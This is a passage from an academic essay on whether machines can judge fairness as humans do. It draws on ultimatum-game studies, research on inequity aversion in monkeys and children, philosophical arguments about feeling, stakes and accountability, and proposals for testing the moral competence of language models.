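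People can therefore act against unfairness without a measurable rise in arousal. Skin conductance is a crude measure, though, and may miss mild indignation. *Video games as stimuli in neuroimaging studies* describes a follow-up with brain scans in which the anterior insula responded to unfair offers whether they affected the participant or the other person. A sceptic could also make the weaker claim that people learn what unfairness is by resenting it and can later apply the idea calmly, as a judge does in court. Véliz's view is close to this, since she requires a judge to have felt pleasure and pain at some time, but not to feel something at every verdict. But if feeling is only how people acquire the ability to judge fairness, sceptics would still have to show that a machine without feelings could not acquire it another way.

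People who lack moral feelings could provide evidence against this view. Véliz notes that psychopaths often have normal or high intelligence and can talk about moral arguments, but show no genuine remorse or guilt. She concludes that intelligence doesn't guarantee an appreciation of morality. If psychopaths judged unfamiliar divisions as other people do, and changed their verdicts for the same reasons, she would have to weaken her claim or explain why this was only imitation. The same behaviour in a machine wouldn't count against her view in this way, because she denies that a behavioural copy is enough. A language model's report of being angry wouldn't count either, since the model has learned from people who report anger. Véliz would need evidence that the machine was sentient, and she thinks it would probably need a body like ours.

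### Having something to lose

The best-known recent version of the argument from stakes is a 2019 article on feeling machines by the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio. Living things have to keep their temperature, energy and much else within narrow limits, and Damasio thinks feelings are how we experience the state of that regulation. He and Man proposed building robots from soft, easily damaged materials with sensors throughout, so that a robot would have to look after itself and events could be good or bad for it. They were hopeful about such machines, but a sceptic can accept their premise and point out that today's language models have nothing comparable to look after.

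A person who refuses two dollars out of ten gives up a cup of coffee. A language model has no use for two dollars, so when it refuses the same offer, the x in Fehr and Schmidt's formula doesn't stand for anything the model could enjoy or miss. Most people seem to see it this way. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) describes a survey in which 299 people rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that machines need or desire money. The average was 26, compared with 83 for humans. The average for machines rose to 65 when the question was whether they behave as if they desire money because someone has programmed them that way.

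The argument is strongest against first-person complaints, because "I got too little" means little if getting nothing would have been enough for the speaker. A judgement about other people's shares is different. Dana can be short-changed whether or not her friend stands to lose anything, and courts even remove judges who have a stake in the case. Having a stake did make some difference in the brain. In the scanning study, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, responded only to unfairness towards the participants themselves. But participants rejected unfair offers as often for a third party, when they neither gained nor lost by the decision, as when the money was their own.

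A defender of the argument could say that judges understand other people's needs because they have needs of their own outside the courtroom. Suppose two hikers share their last four litres of water equally, and one of them has a fever. Someone who has been thirsty may notice at once that equal shares are unfair, while a machine might count two litres each and approve. This is a reason to expect certain mistakes from a machine, but it doesn't show that the machine can't judge fairness at all. A language model may not even make this mistake, because people have written so much about thirst and illness.

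The sceptic needs to say what kind of need would be enough for a machine to make a first-person complaint about unfairness. Suppose two robots share a charging point for ten hours a day, and each needs four hours to keep working. One takes eight hours and leaves two for the other, which soon stops. Getting less time now has a consequence for the second robot that doesn't depend on what a designer chose to reward. But that isn't enough, because a car also stops without petrol and nobody thinks it has been cheated. The second robot would at least have to detect the shortage, trace it to the other robot's behaviour and try to change how the time is shared.

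Véliz would still object. She regards talk of an AI system's "drives" as figurative, because the system feels nothing like the hunger that moves us. If she is right, upkeep alone isn't enough, and the argument from stakes becomes the argument from feeling again. Someone who thinks that stakes matter even without feeling should accept that the robot with two hours of charge has a complaint.

Researchers could test whether stakes add anything by training two groups of agents in the same way, except that agents in one group would stop running if they received too little. Agents in the other group would earn rewards but keep running however little they earned. If both groups came to object to small shares in the same circumstances, including circumstances absent from their training, defenders of the argument would have to accept that this pattern of judgement does not require real needs. If only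 the agents that could stop running objected, that would be the first direct evidence for the argument.

### Making demands and answering for them

The argument from accountability starts with what people do when they call something unfair. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Darwall considers someone who is standing on your foot. You could tell him that pain is bad, which gives anyone who can stop it a reason to do so. Or you could demand that he move, and expect him to recognise your authority to demand it. Darwall thinks moral obligation is tied to demands of this second kind. If a complaint of unfairness works the same way, Dana is holding Tom to something he owes her, as well as telling him that the world would be better if she had another $55.

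The psychologist Michael Tomasello offers an evolutionary explanation for this idea in *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016). He argues that early humans came to depend on partners for food, learned to see those partners as equally deserving, and protested when one of them took too much. Unlike an animal growling over a carcass, someone who protests in this way assumes that the offender accepts the same standard. On his account, a creature that had never been a partner in this sense could recognise unequal shares but would have no one to make claims on.

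Other philosophers focus on acting for the right reasons. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015), writing about autonomous weapons, imagine a soldier who obeys the rules of war but doesn't see harm to other people as a reason not to do something. They think there is something wrong with sending him to kill, even if his conduct is faultless, and that the same is true of a weapon that can't act for moral reasons. Robert Sparrow (2021) adds that the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. For example, "You have to forgive him" has more force from a woman who has forgiven worse than from a machine that has never had anyone to forgive.

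Véliz worries about the practical consequences of blaming algorithms. When an algorithm wrongs people, they look for redress from those who designed it, used it and should have supervised it. She describes algorithms that search for poor people with signs of trauma or debt and direct them to expensive colleges whose diplomas are worth little. Blaming the algorithms would excuse the colleges and the programmers. Punishing the algorithms would be only for show, because they value nothing and so have nothing to lose.

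A good reply is that judging and demanding are separate abilities. A historian can judge that a medieval king's tax was unfair, although she can't demand anything from him. She still answers to her readers, who may ask for her reasons and think less of her if her reasons are bad. A machine can also give reasons and revise a verdict, but its operators bear the consequences of its mistakes. That is a strong reason to keep them liable, much as an employer is liable for an employee, but it doesn't show that the machine judged badly or that it didn't judge.

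Another reply, drawn from the evolutionary models, is that machines become accountable when others can leave them or damage their reputation. Darwall would probably not accept this. A shopkeeper who pays protection money responds to pressure, but he doesn't recognise that the gang has a right to the money. A machine that offers better terms only because partners keep leaving doesn't recognise their right to better terms either. To be accountable in Darwall's sense, it would have to treat a complaint as a reason to act even when the person complaining has no power over it.

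### Whom people treat as a partner

If fairness belongs to relations among accountable beings, we might expect people to apply it differently when a machine is involved. Part of the evidence comes from the experiment by Knoch and colleagues. In ten of the twenty games, a computer chose the offer at random, so the human partner was not responsible for it. People accepted the lowest offer 67% of the time in these games, compared with 24% when the partner had chosen it. They also rated it as less unfair. Responsibility therefore affected their judgements of fairness as well as their choices, as the argument from accountability would predict.

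Comparisons between human and computer partners are less consistent. Sanfey's participants rejected low offers more often from a person than from a computer, but *Differences in other-directed emotion regulation tracks connectivity between amygdala and prefrontal regions* reports similar acceptance of offers from the two. Where people do treat a computer more leniently, they may have a practical reason. *How social cognition can inform social decision making* points out that a person whose offer is rejected may make a better one next time, while a computer may repeat the same offer regardless.

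Von Schenk and colleagues studied instead how fairly people treat machines. They reviewed 160 earlier studies and found that in 132, participants were told nothing about what happened to the machine's earnings. They then recruited 1,198 Americans, 899 of whom made decisions. Each played 30 rounds of either a dictator game or a game in which the partner moved first and could be kind or unkind. In every round, participants chose between a division that favoured them and one that was less favourable. The partner was a person or a machine, and the instructions about the machine's earnings varied.

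The economists estimated how much weight, w, people gave to a partner's payoff:

U = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × partner's payoff

When someone is ahead, w equals Fehr and Schmidt's β, because x − β(x − y) equals (1 − β)x + βy. When someone is behind, w equals minus their α, so a negative weight means the person dislikes the partner's lead.

| Partner, and who received its earnings | Rate of sharing | Weight on the partner's payoff when ahead |
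|---|---|---|
| Human, who kept them | 29.9% | 0.35 |
| Machine; another participant | 24.3% | 0.24 |
| Machine; its programmer | 23.5% | 0.25 |
| Machine; the machine itself | 13.4% | about 0 |
| Machine; nobody | 9.4% | about 0 |
| Machine; participants not told | 14.5% | about 0 |

A weight of 0.35 means that a person who is ahead will give up about 53 pence to bring a human partner another pound. The figure was about 31 pence for a machine whose earnings went to a human, and close to nothing for other machines. People also repaid kindness from a machine only if a human would receive its earnings. They therefore treated machines much like people when a human benefited, though they still shared somewhat less.

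Whether the partner was a human or a machine made no such difference when people were behind. The average weights were −0.07 with a human partner and between −0.12 and 0.04 with machines. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that people dislike being behind whoever their partner is, but averages this close to zero could also mean that most people in this experiment didn't mind very much.

Participants who received no information seem to have believed what suited them. A person who has just kept most of the money has a motive to think that nobody lost by it. When asked afterwards where the machine's earnings went, 42% of these participants said that nobody received them, compared with 18% of 150 people who read the same instructions but had no money to divide.

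These results fit the view that people treat a machine as a stand-in for someone else rather than as a party with claims of its own, but they don't show that a machine could never be such a party. When the machine "kept" its earnings, the experimenters didn't pay them out, so a generous choice wasted the money. A better test would give the earnings to a machine that needed them, such as the robot short of charge. If people then shared with it and accepted its complaints as justified, even though no human benefited, Tomasello's followers would have to admit that a partner need not be human.

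Darwall's argument concerns what deserves this treatment, so the evidence that matters to him would have to come from the machine's own conduct. Suppose a system has underpaid one partner, who has nowhere else to go, and has properly paid another, who threatens to leave unless he gets more. If it raised the first partner's share, refused the second and did the same in unfamiliar cases, it would be responding to the merits of a complaint and not to pressure. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would also want to know that it gave the first partner more because it owed her more. Sparrow could still object that the system has no life behind its words, but that objection concerns whose moral claims deserve to be heard, which a bargaining experiment could not settle.

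## Whether human fairness is inherited or learned

Disagreement about whether machines can judge fairness as humans do is partly disagreement about where humans get their sense of fairness. If people inherit mental mechanisms dedicated to fairness, a language model may lack them even though its training text contains the judgments they produce. If people mostly learn what is fair from one another, a machine might learn it from them too.

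An inherited response would probably appear early in life and in every society, and other species might have related responses. A learned one would probably vary with what the people around a child do. These are only rough guides, because children everywhere learn some of the same things, such as that fire burns, and some inherited traits, such as beards, appear late and vary a good deal.

### Monkeys, cucumber and grapes

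Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported the experiment that started the animal research in *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003). Their main results come from five female brown capuchins. An experimenter gave a monkey a small stone, and the monkey could hand it back in return for food. Her partner sat in the next compartment, where each could see what the other received. All the monkeys preferred grapes to cucumber, but they would normally exchange a stone for cucumber without fuss. Each monkey had 50 chances to do so in each of four conditions. Emory University (2003) published these rates of completed exchange:

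| Condition | What the monkey saw before her own turn | Exchanges completed |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Her partner exchanged a stone for cucumber | 95% |
| Inequality | Her partner exchanged a stone for a grape | 60% |
| Effort control | Her partner got a grape for nothing | 20% |
| Food control | The experimenter put a grape in the partner's empty place | 55% |

In the failed exchanges, the monkeys either didn't return the stone or refused the cucumber, and they sometimes threw one or the other out of the chamber.

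The food control casts doubt on the idea that the monkeys were objecting to unequal rewards. Nobody received the grape, yet the monkeys refused about as often as when a partner ate it. No grapes were in sight in the equality condition, so the monkeys may simply have lost interest in cucumber when they could see something better. In a 2004 reply to critics, Brosnan and de Waal pointed out that refusals became more common during a test when a partner was getting grapes and less common when the grapes just piled up. A new statistical comparison showed that the two trends differed. This is a reasonable answer, but it rests on five animals, and the males in preliminary tests had shown no reaction to inequality.

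Refusing the cucumber is also puzzling because it widens the gap between the monkeys. Suppose cucumber is worth 1 to a monkey and a grape is worth 3. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, accepting the cucumber while the partner has a grape is worth 1 − 2α, where α measures how much the monkey dislikes being behind. Refusing it is worth −3α, because the partner keeps the grape. Accepting is therefore better by 1 + α, so the more a monkey dislikes being behind, the more reason it has to take the cucumber. Brosnan and de Waal accept that their monkeys could not reduce the inequality. They claim only to have found a precursor of human inequity aversion, a negative reaction when someone else gets a better reward for the same task. They argue that this reaction could help an animal in the wild, because its partner might share more or it might find a better partner.

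By 2014 Brosnan and de Waal had developed this into a two-stage account. First-order, or disadvantageous, inequity aversion warns an animal that it is gaining too little from cooperation. Second-order, or advantageous, inequity aversion helps an animal keep a partner who might otherwise become dissatisfied and leave, but it requires the animal to anticipate that dissatisfaction and give up an immediate gain. They thought the first kind was widespread among species that cooperate with non-relatives, such as capuchins and chimpanzees, and missing in less cooperative ones, such as orangutans. They found evidence of the second kind only in chimpanzees and humans.

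Part of that evidence comes from a version of the ultimatum game in which chimpanzees chose between a token for an equal division of food and a token for an unequal one. They chose the equal token more often when their partner had to agree. But human proposers also offer more when the other player can refuse, and this alone doesn't show that they dislike getting more than the other player. Other ultimatum experiments with chimpanzees found no such shift toward equal division.

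ICCI's *Do chimpanzees really care about equity*, a post on a cognition and culture site, questions why capuchins or chimpanzees would have a sense of fairness when cooperation plays so small a part in their lives. Brosnan and de Waal answer this kind of doubt by pointing out that both species hunt in groups.

### Inequality or disappointment

Experiments with few animals can easily mislead, so Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024) pooled the raw data from 23 studies in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*. The data covered 302 animals from 18 species and 60,430 observations. In each study, an animal could accept or reject a reward while a partner received something.

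Researchers compared two explanations for why an animal refuses cucumber when its partner gets a grape. The inequity hypothesis is that it refuses because the partner is getting the grape. The disappointment hypothesis is that it refuses because it has seen a grape and isn't getting one, regardless of the partner. The second hypothesis predicts just as many refusals when an experimenter merely shows the animal the grape.

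Their statistical model estimates how much a condition raises the logarithm of the odds of refusal, where the odds are the chance of refusing divided by the chance of not refusing. The last column below converts those estimates into the factor by which the condition multiplies the odds. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Animals | Estimate | Odds of refusal multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
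| Partner treated better, against all other conditions | 302 | 0.257 (−0.029 to 0.543) | 1.29 (0.97 to 1.72) |
| Better food on show, against none on show | 302 | 0.513 (0.108 to 0.955) | 1.67 (1.11 to 2.60) |
| Partner treated better, against better food only on show | 244 | −0.001 (−0.392 to 0.347) | 1.00 (0.68 to 1.41) |

By the first estimate, an animal that normally refused 10% of rewards would refuse about 12.6% when its partner did better, but this effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). By the second, it would refuse about 15.7% when better food was on show, and this effect was significant. The third comparison matters most because it tests whether giving the grape to a partner has any effect beyond showing it, and the best estimate is that it has none.

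The title is accurate, but these results don't rule out inequity aversion. In the five capuchin studies, which included 43 animals, the estimate for inequality was 0.375, with a range from −0.294 to 0.979. At the top of that range, inequality would multiply the odds of refusal by 2.7. The data on capuchins, the species that began the debate, are therefore compatible with a strong effect or with none. The researchers planned only the first comparison in advance. They left out experiments in which animals worked together, and those with dogs, because the outcomes weren't comparable.

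An animal may also feel social disappointment, objecting that a human who could have given it a grape chose not to. *Inequity aversion in dogs*, a review, describes a 2017 test of this by Engelmann and colleagues, in which either a person or a machine gave food to chimpanzees. The chimpanzees refused food more often when a person gave it, whether or not a partner was there to benefit. In *Social disappointment and partner presence affect long-tailed macaque refusal behaviour*, Titchener, Thiriau and colleagues (2023) found that a partner's presence also affected the macaques' refusals, but they did not conclude that the monkeys were averse to inequity.

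A study of bonobos provides the best reply so far to the objection that animals are reacting only to the sight of better food. Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025), in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, repeated an earlier token experiment with six bonobos and combined the results with the original data. The odds that a bonobo would exchange its token were 3.25 times higher when its partner got the same food than when its partner got better food. Both foods were visible in both conditions, so seeing better food cannot explain the difference.

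Radovanović and colleagues then repeated the test with either a person or a machine giving out the food. The bonobos refused most when a machine gave the better food to a partner, which is hard to explain as disappointment with a person. But they didn't refuse more when a person favoured the partner, although a person had also favoured the partner in the first study. The researchers say they have no plausible explanation for this. Only three bonobos took part in the machine conditions, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies heavily on it.

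Evidence from other methods is also mixed. The review of dog studies reports that unrewarded dogs kept working longer when alone than when beside a partner who was getting a reward, so disappointment with the experimenter can't fully explain why they stopped. *Exploring the Cognitive Capacities of Japanese Macaques in a Cooperation Game* reports more stress and aggression in monkeys that had cooperated and received the smaller share, but the researchers couldn't rule out that the monkeys had expected the larger one.

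Animals clearly react when they miss a reward they can see, but it remains uncertain whether they mind that somebody else got it. The animal evidence therefore only weakly supports the idea that people inherited inequity aversion from an ancestor they share with monkeys. People could still have inherited it from more recent ancestors. In *Fairness expectations scaffolded the evolution of larger groups*, Ritov, Jacobs and Engelmann (2025) suggest that inequity aversion grew out of expectations about how particular partners should behave.

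### Children who turn down treats

Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. In their inequity game, an experimenter set out treats for two children who sat facing each other. One child could accept the division or reject it, in which case neither child got anything. Sometimes the deciding child would get one treat and the other child four, and sometimes the reverse.

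Unlike a capuchin who throws away her cucumber, a child who rejects an unequal division eliminates the inequality. If each treat is worth 1, then under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, getting one treat while another child gets four is worth 1 − 3α, so a child should reject that division if α is above one third. Getting four while the other child gets one is worth 4 − 3β, so she should reject it only if β is above four thirds, which is higher than Fehr and Schmidt allow. The adults in their model would give away some of an advantage, but wouldn't destroy four treats to avoid having three more than someone else.

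By middle childhood, children in all seven societies rejected divisions that left them with less. Children in only three of the societies also came to reject having more, and they did so at a later age. Felix Warneken, one of the researchers, names these as the United States, Canada and Uganda in *A focus on fairness* (2015), a report on the study. He suggests that adults there may push children to reject having more from early on, while people elsewhere may start to do so as adults, when they trade more. The study couldn't test that, because its oldest participants were 15.

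The two responses also differ when children have no partner. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* reports that children of every age tested sometimes rejected the smaller amount even without a partner, though they did so more often with one. Eight- and nine-year-olds rejected the larger amount only when a partner was present. Rejecting the smaller amount therefore seems to combine the frustration found in animals with a dislike of having less than someone else. *The ontogeny of children's social emotions in response to (un)fairness* makes a similar point, and adds that children who reject having more must overcome their wish for the treats, which in this case conflicts with their wish for fairness.

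If children reject having more because evolution favoured generosity to relatives or to people likely to repay it, we might expect them to treat siblings and friends differently from strangers. In *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion*, Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues (2023) asked Finnish children aged 4 to 8 to divide five erasers among themselves, a sibling, a peer and a stranger. The children could share equally only by throwing one away. The researchers found no sign of either difference. This doesn't show that the response is learned, because children may apply an inherited preference without working out who will repay them.

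Expectations about shares appear much earlier than these refusals. *Young Children's Development of Fairness Preference* describes experiments in which 19-month-olds looked longer when one puppet received both of two items than when each received one. Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect. Similar experiments have found expectations of equal shares at 15 months, and *The Altruism Prioritization Engine* cites evidence from four-month-olds. Infants this young have probably learned little from explanations, which counts in favour of an inherited starting point. But an infant surprised by an unequal division may not object to it, and a preference for symmetry could produce some of these results.

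Older children can also recognize unfairness before they are willing to give up a reward over it. Brosnan and de Waal cite a study in which 85% of the younger children said they would reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game, but only 12.5% did. These children already know what counts as unfair, so part of what develops later may be self-control.

### Offers and punishment in different societies

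In a study published in 2001, Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The most common Machiguenga offer was 15%, the lowest of any group. Brosnan and de Waal think even these offers are too high for completely selfish people with no idea of fairness. But the Machiguenga hardly ever rejected an offer, however low, so they didn't seem to resent low offers as students in Europe and America do. In two groups in Papua New Guinea, people often rejected offers of more than half, probably because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation.

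Henrich and colleagues later added the third-party punishment game. In a 2006 study of 15 populations, people in all of them were willing to pay to punish, and they punished more as divisions became more unequal. The amount of punishment varied greatly between populations, and those that punished more also tended to give more.

In *Markets, religion, community size, and the evolution of fairness and punishment* (2010), Henrich and colleagues looked for what might explain differences between societies in how people play economic games. People made more equal offers in societies that bought more of their food instead of growing, hunting or gathering it. Followers of a world religion, such as Islam or Christianity, also made more equal offers, but only in some of the games. Larger communities punished more. They concluded that fairness towards strangers depends partly on norms and institutions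 that developed over history, and not only on innate psychology.

These are correlations, so trade might make people fairer, or people who already treat strangers fairly might find it easier to trade. Either way, a single inherited preference for equal shares, equally strong everywhere, would not predict such large differences. What counts as a fair share can vary too. *Reward type influences adults' rejections of inequality in a task* notes that fairness develops in broadly similar ways across cultures, but that cultures differ in how much they favor merit or equality.

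### Whether similarity shows an inherited module

Cosmides, Tooby and other evolutionary psychologists infer from similarities between cultures that people inherit specialised mental procedures, or modules, for dealing with one another. Each module evolved to solve a particular problem and works automatically, as face recognition does. These psychologists argue that if societies that have had no contact judge cheats alike, they probably inherited that response from common ancestors.

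Garvey (2018), in *The evolution of morality and its rollback*, replies that some rules are a good idea almost anywhere. Many societies forbid murder and enforce promises, and people in each could have worked out for themselves that these rules would help them live together. The same reasoning applies to fair shares. Children in all seven societies that Blake and colleagues studied have probably seen someone else get more and found that protesting sometimes works, so they could all learn to object without inheriting a module for it.

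Garvey doesn't deny that such modules evolved in the Stone Age, but he argues that people may since have lost them or come to rely on them less. Fish that live in dark caves often lose their eyes, and evolution takes much less time to break a complicated organ than to build one. Courts, contracts and police now do much of what indignation once did, because they can punish a cheat even if the victim stays calm. Children who grow up with these institutions might also develop differently without any genetic change. He presents all this as a possibility to be tested.

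His explanation works better for laws than for children's refusals. A parliament can debate whether to enforce promises, but a four-year-old who refuses one treat has not thought about what makes a good rule. Legal institutions are also a poor substitute for resentment in most everyday cases, because people don't go to the police over small unfairnesses such as an unequal share of a cake. Garvey mentions the capuchins as an example of how modules might underlie our ideas of equal treatment, but the later meta-analysis weakens that example.

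A mental process can become automatic through evolution or through practice, so evolutionary psychologists can't show that fairness is inherited just by pointing out that people often sense unfairness before they have reasoned about it. Fluent readers recognise words just as quickly, and they had to learn to read.

Even though cultures differ, people could inherit a way of judging shares and learn the local standards, as Binmore's comparison with language allows. To test whether people inherit this or learn all of it, researchers would need to follow children who had very different experiences of sharing from infancy. If the children all began at about the same age to mind having less than others, an inherited trait specific to fairness would become much more likely.

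### What this means for machines

Disliking having less than others looks the most inherited. It appears early and in every society that Blake and colleagues studied. Part of this reaction occurs even when there is no one to compare with, and may be the ordinary frustration that other animals also show, while the dislike of being behind someone else may be special to humans. Refusing to have more than others looks more learned, because it appears later and in fewer societies. Enforcing norms on behalf of others seems to be partly inherited and partly learned. Some people in every population will pay to do it, but how much they pay and what they count as a violation depend heavily on where they live. Garvey notes that researchers still disagree about whether other animals punish on behalf of third parties.

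This is encouraging for those who think machines can learn fairness from text, since their argument requires only that learned norms settle most particular cases. People also write about their inherited responses. A model that has never tasted anything can learn from text that most people prefer grapes to cucumber, and it could learn in the same way when people resent a smaller share. So even if human fairness is inherited, a machine could still match people's verdicts and how they change with circumstances, though it would be less likely to reach them by the same process.

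Functionalism is compatible with human fairness being either inherited or learned, but the experiments show more precisely what a machine would have to reproduce. Children reject a small share more often when someone else gets the larger one than when nobody does. A machine that rejected the small share equally often in both cases would be showing disappointment rather than judging how its share compared with another's.

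The sceptics' strongest evidence is the frustration children show when alone, because it depends on wanting the treats. If people's complaints about their own shares come from wanting things for themselves, a language model that wants nothing lacks the part of human fairness that looks most inherited.

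## What would show that a machine's fairness judgement is human-like

When a machine and a person both call a division unfair, the machine may have compared the shares, repeated something from its training text or followed a crude rule about small numbers. To tell which it did, researchers need cases where these methods would give different answers.

### The moral Turing test

Alan Turing proposed judging a computer by whether people could tell its answers from a human's. In 2000 the philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser applied the idea to morality. In their moral Turing test, a judge compares what a human and a machine say about moral questions, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Because a machine could fail this test by answering better than a person would, they also described a comparative version, in which the judge decides whose answers are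 more moral and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the human.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran simplified forms of both tests with GPT-4. Philosophy undergraduates explained why ten acts, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, were or weren't wrong. The researchers kept the best explanation of each act and asked GPT-4 to write a short one too. Then 286 American adults compared the pairs without knowing that a computer had written half the answers, and rated GPT-4's higher on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness. When the researchers revealed that one answer in each pair was by a computer, participants identified it more often than they would have by guessing. GPT-4 had passed the comparative test but failed the original one, possibly because its answers seemed too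 good.

A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the high ratings to style. Style may also explain the results of a later study, reported by the technology news site The Decoder. On almost every measure, 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas above that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes an ethics column for the *New York Times*. Bohn, among others, still defends the moral Turing test, in *The Moral Turing Test*. But the test measures what judges think of a machine's answers, and people may prefer an answer because it is tidy.

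Comparing verdicts directly avoids the problem of style, but agreement is still weak evidence. Suppose a test contains 100 divisions of money, and in 90 of them the two recipients did the same amount of work. A machine that ignores work could agree with human judges on all 90 and, by luck, on half of the rest, for a score of 95%.

A result is evidence for one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. An offer of 40% in the ultimatum game is weak evidence that a system judges fairness as people do, because a system that repeats the published average would make it too. Suppose a system would pass another test 70% of the time if it judged offers as people do, but only 5% of the time if it repeated the average. A pass would multiply the odds in favour of human-like judgement by 14. These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate, but they show why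 one such test can provide more evidence than many tests that a system would probably pass under either explanation.

Most researchers have nevertheless relied on easy cases. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that the vast majority used ready-made scenarios that draw attention to the morally relevant facts. They also found that evaluations put too much weight on whether the verdict was accurate.

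### The facsimile problem

In February 2026, Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing the moral competence of language models. Haas had earlier proposed the gridworld agent that trades profit against fair dealing. The team distinguishes moral performance, which means giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which means giving them because of morally relevant considerations.

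The main obstacle is the facsimile problem. Nothing in a language model's design guarantees that the process behind an answer resembles the moral reasoning the answer seems to express, as Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) summarise it in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the problem more simply as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data.

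Haas and colleagues recommend adversarial tests, which try to make a facsimile fail. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of a university where one of them works, they want questions that can't have been in models' training data. Suppose four flatmates share a freezer that breaks down unless it is at least half full. Three of them own almost no frozen food, and the fourth fills most of the space. He is doing the others a favour, although stories about shared kitchens usually make such a person the villain. A model that labels him greedy is probably repeating the pattern in those stories.

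They also want testers to put the same question in several forms, because changing the form can change a model's answer. In one case they cite, models gave different and even opposite answers to identical questions when asked to reply briefly in their own words instead of choosing from a list. In *MORABLES*, Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) tested models on the morals of fables and found that even the best contradicted their own answers in roughly 20% of cases, depending on the framing.

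The roadmap's second challenge is moral multidimensionality, meaning that a verdict can depend on many considerations at once. UAB Reporter gives the example of lying to one's spouse, which people usually excuse if the lie is part of a surprise party, but not because it is a Monday. A tester should therefore vary relevant and irrelevant facts separately. If a model judges Tom's split with Dana much more leniently when he works six hours and she works two, but hardly changes its verdict when they do the job on a Thursday, it is responding to the right fact. If its verdict changes about as much in both cases, it may only be reacting to new wording.

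The third challenge is pluralism, because moral standards vary between cultures and areas of life. Haas and colleagues suggest that the world may eventually need a joint effort to develop tests for particular cultures. The difficulty is clear for fairness, since offers in the ultimatum game vary widely between societies. A tester has to choose whose judgements the machine should match before deciding whether it has failed.

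People treat a shared loss a little differently from a shared gain, even when everyone ends up with the same amounts, although many philosophers would say that the description shouldn't matter. A machine that ignored the description might be a better judge than we are, but it would be less like us. A test of human-likeness therefore has to give people and the machine the same reworded cases and compare how much their judgements change. Inconsistency is evidence against the machine's human-likeness only where people are more consistent, or inconsistent in a different way.

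An adversarial test can expose a facsimile if the machine fails it, but a machine may pass only because the tester didn't find its weak point. Haas and colleagues therefore call for confirmatory tests as well. For fairness, one such test is to predict exactly how a human-like judge would respond to an unfamiliar situation, and then see whether the machine responds that way.

### Facts that nobody has highlighted

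Someone who writes a test question about fairness normally includes the facts that matter and leaves out most of the others, so part of the judging is done before anyone answers the question. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested whether language models could pick out the relevant facts themselves.

In the first experiment, six models and a group of ordinary people responded to 12 published scenarios. They listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why each mattered, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Another 590 people compared the responses in pairs. Four of the six models did better than the human group at identifying the relevant features, and none did significantly worse on any of the five tasks.

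For the second experiment, the researchers took 12 scenarios from an unpublished collection, removed morally loaded language and hid the relevant features among irrelevant details. This time, three of the six models did significantly worse than people at identifying what mattered, and the other three did about as well as people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's performance changed most between the two experiments. The published estimates imply that assessors would prefer its list of features to the human one about 53% of the time in the first experiment and 41% in the second.

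The drop is modest. The second set of scenarios highlighted the relevant facts less and was absent from the models' training text, so the models may have done worse for either reason or both. A cleaner design would use only new scenarios and write each in two versions, one with the relevant fact highlighted and one without. Professional philosophers also took part in the second experiment and did no better than anyone else, which suggests either that expertise doesn't help people notice what matters or that the assessors couldn't recognise expertise.

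Newer models give a more favourable picture. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined a benchmark in which philosophers had written a list of points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. (Lazar had also worked on the study by Kilov and colleagues.) Models had scored poorly when they wrote free analyses, so Zhu and Lazar gave them the philosophers' own task of writing the list:

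| Model | Philosophers' points covered in a free analysis | Covered in a list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |

The models evidently know much more about what can matter than they mention unprompted. But LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small and much weaker model, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at writing lists, so writing a good list may take little more than a general knowledge of moral considerations. Zhu and Lazar distinguish the knowledge that a list demonstrates from the ability to organise it into a reasonable answer.

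A researcher could test this for fairness with two versions of the story about the two hikers who share their last four litres of water equally. One version states that the second hiker has a fever. The other mentions, among remarks about the view and the path, that she has kept her coat on in the midday sun and left her lunch. A person might notice that detail and wonder whether equal shares are right. A model that objects to the equal split only in the first version can take illness into account when it is stated, but has failed to infer it from the signs in the second.

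### Changing what a rejection pays

The ultimatum game is a more precise test, because theories of fairness make numerical predictions about it. Suppose two players have 100 points to divide. If the responder rejects the proposer's offer, the responder gets 40 points and the proposer gets none, whereas in the usual game both would get none.

A responder who only wants money compares the offer with 40 and rejects anything lower.

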